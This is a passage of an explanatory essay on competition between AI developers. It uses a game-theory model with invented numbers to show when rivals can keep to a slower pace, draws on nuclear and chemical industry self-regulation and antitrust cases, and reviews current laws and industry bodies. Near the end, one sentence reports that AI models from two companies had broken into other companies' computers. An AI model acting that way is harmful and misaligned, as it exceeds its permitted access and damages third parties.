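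Companies that put the risk at 2 or 7 percent would build at any level of trust, so neither the speeches nor avoiding the word "race" would change their decisions. Slowing them down would take better evidence of the danger or a penalty for ignoring it. It is hard to tell how much race talk has mattered in practice, because the executives who talk most about racing may have already decided to race.

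### When can two rivals keep to a slower pace?

The example so far has only one round, while real companies can watch each other and respond. Repetition helps them cooperate only if they can see what the others did. A company that never learns whether its rival kept an agreement can't reward restraint or punish cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh work out how much two firms need to see. Each firm can set its speed anywhere from zero to full at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what current safety methods can handle. If it goes past that point, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The two firms are pacing when they advance exactly as fast as safety does.

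A firm's profit rises at a rate *α* with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *α* is 100 percent a year at full speed, *β* is 60 percent, and safety improves at 80 percent of full speed. Suppose also that the yearly risk does not depend on how far the leader's progress is ahead of safety.

Each firm's profit grows at 40 percent a year if both firms race and 32 percent if both pace. Because of this 8-point difference, both would rather race when the yearly risk is below 8 percent. In symbols, pacing requires a risk of at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

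If a leading firm faces a rival that will always race, it can avoid the danger by slowing to the pace of safety for a while, but it gives up 20 points of growth. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 20 percent here. Between 8 and 20 percent, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. If safety improved at 90 percent of full speed, the two boundaries would fall to 4 and 10 percent, so faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk.

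The firms' interests can still be far from the public's. At a 5 percent risk of disaster a year, both firms in the example prefer racing, although the risk over ten years is about 39 percent. In the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the leader slows down while the other firm keeps racing until the two are level. A leader that is already far ahead of safety won't do this, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

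#### Why secret models make it harder

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. Each firm deters the other from speeding up by threatening to race from then on if it sees this happen.

If a firm breaks the agreement and races for six months before its rival notices, it gains a lead equal, in the example, to about five weeks of full-speed progress. Because the rival can never go faster than full speed, the firm can keep this lead, and its profits stay about 6 percent higher than if the two were level. The firm has to weigh that gain, together with faster growth, against the danger of the race that follows.

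The next table applies their formula to the same invented numbers and assumes that firms discount future profits at 50 percent a year. The rate has to be high because profits in the model grow so fast.

| Yearly risk from racing | Longest delay at which the firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | None |
| 8.5% | 3 months |
| 9% | 6 months |
| 10% | 12 months |
| 12% | 25 months |
| 20% or more | Any |

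When racing is only slightly worse than pacing, even a short period of secrecy is enough to break the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release, for example by letting an outside group such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, work inside the company. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Besides reassuring the public, this could shorten the period of secrecy from months to weeks if the evaluators are allowed to tell rivals how advanced the internal models are.

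This result assumes that both firms know how much danger they are in. In practice, two companies could agree to stay within what safety methods can handle and then disagree about where that limit is. Relying on the threat to race forever is also dangerous because a false report of cheating would set it off, so Askell and colleagues recommended some forgiveness. Safety in the model improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the result is about delay and can't show whether firms would pay for enough safety research.

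### Lessons from nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Participating companies promised to improve their environmental and safety performance.

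According to Askell and colleagues, observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful than Responsible Care. One possible reason is that the institute, unlike Responsible Care, has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties.

Studies of the chemical programme are discouraging. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported in 2013 that joining the programme raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside it. A company could join, enjoy the better reputation, and leave the expensive work to others. If nobody expels or fines members that do this, buyers can learn very little from a company's membership.

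The nuclear institute could put pressure on a badly run company. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sharply criticised the plant's owner, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988. Criticism from other nuclear companies mattered more because the regulator was keeping the plant closed.

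But nuclear operators had an easier problem than AI developers. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies with regulated prices, so an operator lost no customers by sharing safety information or closing a reactor for repairs. An accident at one plant could also turn the public against all of them. AI developers have some of the same reason to worry about each other's accidents, but they compete for the same customers, and a careful developer can lose sales to a careless one. It would probably take stronger penalties to make them cooperate on safety as the nuclear operators did.

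de Neufville separates races from simpler problems of coordination, such as agreeing on a common platform, where each developer's interests mostly match the group's. A voluntary body may be enough for that second kind of problem. For example, developers all save effort if they report dangerous faults in the same format. No such body can be expected to solve every AI problem alone, and neither can regulation or the market, so de Neufville favours a mixture of the three.

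### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on, even for the sake of safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's rule that barred its members from competing on price. The association had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors can't defend such a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

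An agreement among AI developers to delay new models might face the same difficulty. It would limit what customers could buy, and the companies would defend it by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. Sharing test methods or warning each other about a security flaw carries much less legal risk, because neither stops a company from selling anything. Askell and colleagues cite US government guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but the two agencies that issued them withdrew them in December 2024, which made it harder for companies to know in advance what was allowed.

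Regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had technology that could clean exhaust better than the law required, and they agreed not to compete on exceeding that requirement. Their engineers had met to discuss technical matters, much as AI safety researchers might.

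Fudenberg and Koh find a similar possibility in theory. In some conditions, two firms can both earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety than by pacing. Companies free to coordinate might therefore choose a more profitable arrangement that increases the risk to everyone else.

A government can avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a rule, even one that would restrict all of them, and they can then obey it without a private agreement. Grace asks why the four executives don't simply settle the matter among themselves. A practical answer is that they could end up in court if they privately agreed to pause, but they can safely ask Congress to impose a pause.

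### What have companies and lawmakers agreed to?

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders and several charities put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research, and in 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models.

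The forum does much of the joint research that the 2019 paper recommended. The sums are small, since $10 million is about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Unlike the nuclear institute, the forum has no regulator behind it that can close a member's operations. The forum can help companies that already want to be careful, but it gives the others little reason to change.

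The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, adds safety audits. It is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan expects it to do little to slow the race. The comparison with Responsible Care suggests another weakness, because a company that fails an audit can carry on as before. Still, an auditor who publishes a bad result gives customers and lawmakers information they would otherwise lack.

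State laws make some safety measures mandatory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

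These laws make it harder for developers to hide what they are doing but leave them largely free to decide how careful to be. A company that must publish a framework can publish a weak one. It can also drop commitments from its framework later, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause training.

Annual audits are also slow compared with AI development. If a company breaks an agreement just after an audit, its rivals might not find out for a year. In the earlier example, firms can keep pacing with a 12-month delay in detection only if racing carries a risk of about 10 percent a year. The Illinois audits might not reveal such a breach, since they cover safety practices and no law limits how fast companies develop AI.

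### The five factors since 2019

Trust between developers has grown in some ways and weakened in others. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found, which suggests at least some trust between them. But both companies' safety policies now depend partly on what rivals do. Conditional promises like these can support cooperation if each company can see that the others are being careful, but they fail if each waits for the others to begin.

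The shared benefit of careful development has probably grown, because companies now have much more to protect. A disaster that led governments to shut down AI services would have cost OpenAI little revenue in 2019, but today it could cost the industry many billions of dollars a month. However, market growth has also made it more rewarding to take customers from a rival. The inequality in the 2019 paper depends on the difference between those two payoffs, so a larger market doesn't necessarily favour cooperation. Companies also haven't adopted the paper's idea of sharing the gains from winning, and OpenAI still competes with Anthropic despite the clause in its charter about assisting a competitor.

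A developer that takes precautions alone still risks losing ground to its rivals. OpenAI said its pause in the summer of 2026 put it at a disadvantage. State laws give some protection by requiring large rivals to publish safety frameworks and report incidents too. But they don't protect a company that spends an extra two months testing from one that doesn't, and the New York law exempts developers below its revenue threshold.

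The advantage of being careless while others are careful has probably increased. Because Anthropic has fixed computing bills, a delay costs it far more than it would have cost a small laboratory in 2019. The legal penalties are tiny by comparison. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

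Companies' view of the shared downside has changed most. In 2019, an AI system breaking into other companies' computers was hypothetical. By the end of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had done it, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement supporting pacing (cited by Fudenberg and Koh). Such warnings should make mutual carelessness less attractive to companies.

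But this factor helps less with a catastrophe than the paper's list suggests. As in the earlier race for a prize that isn't worth having, a catastrophe would harm a company just as much whether or not it had joined the race. A company that is sure its rival will build is therefore no more willing to hold back when the catastrophe would be worse.

A company that fears disaster more is less tempted to build while its rival holds back. In the two-company example, at a 20 percent risk, doubling the loss from a disaster from 900 to 1,800 lowers the payoff for building alone from −100 to −280. The company will then hold back if it sees more than a 12.5 percent chance that its rival will too, down from 29 percent. It still needs some evidence that the rival is holding back, and neither the White House accord nor the state laws require companies to provide any.
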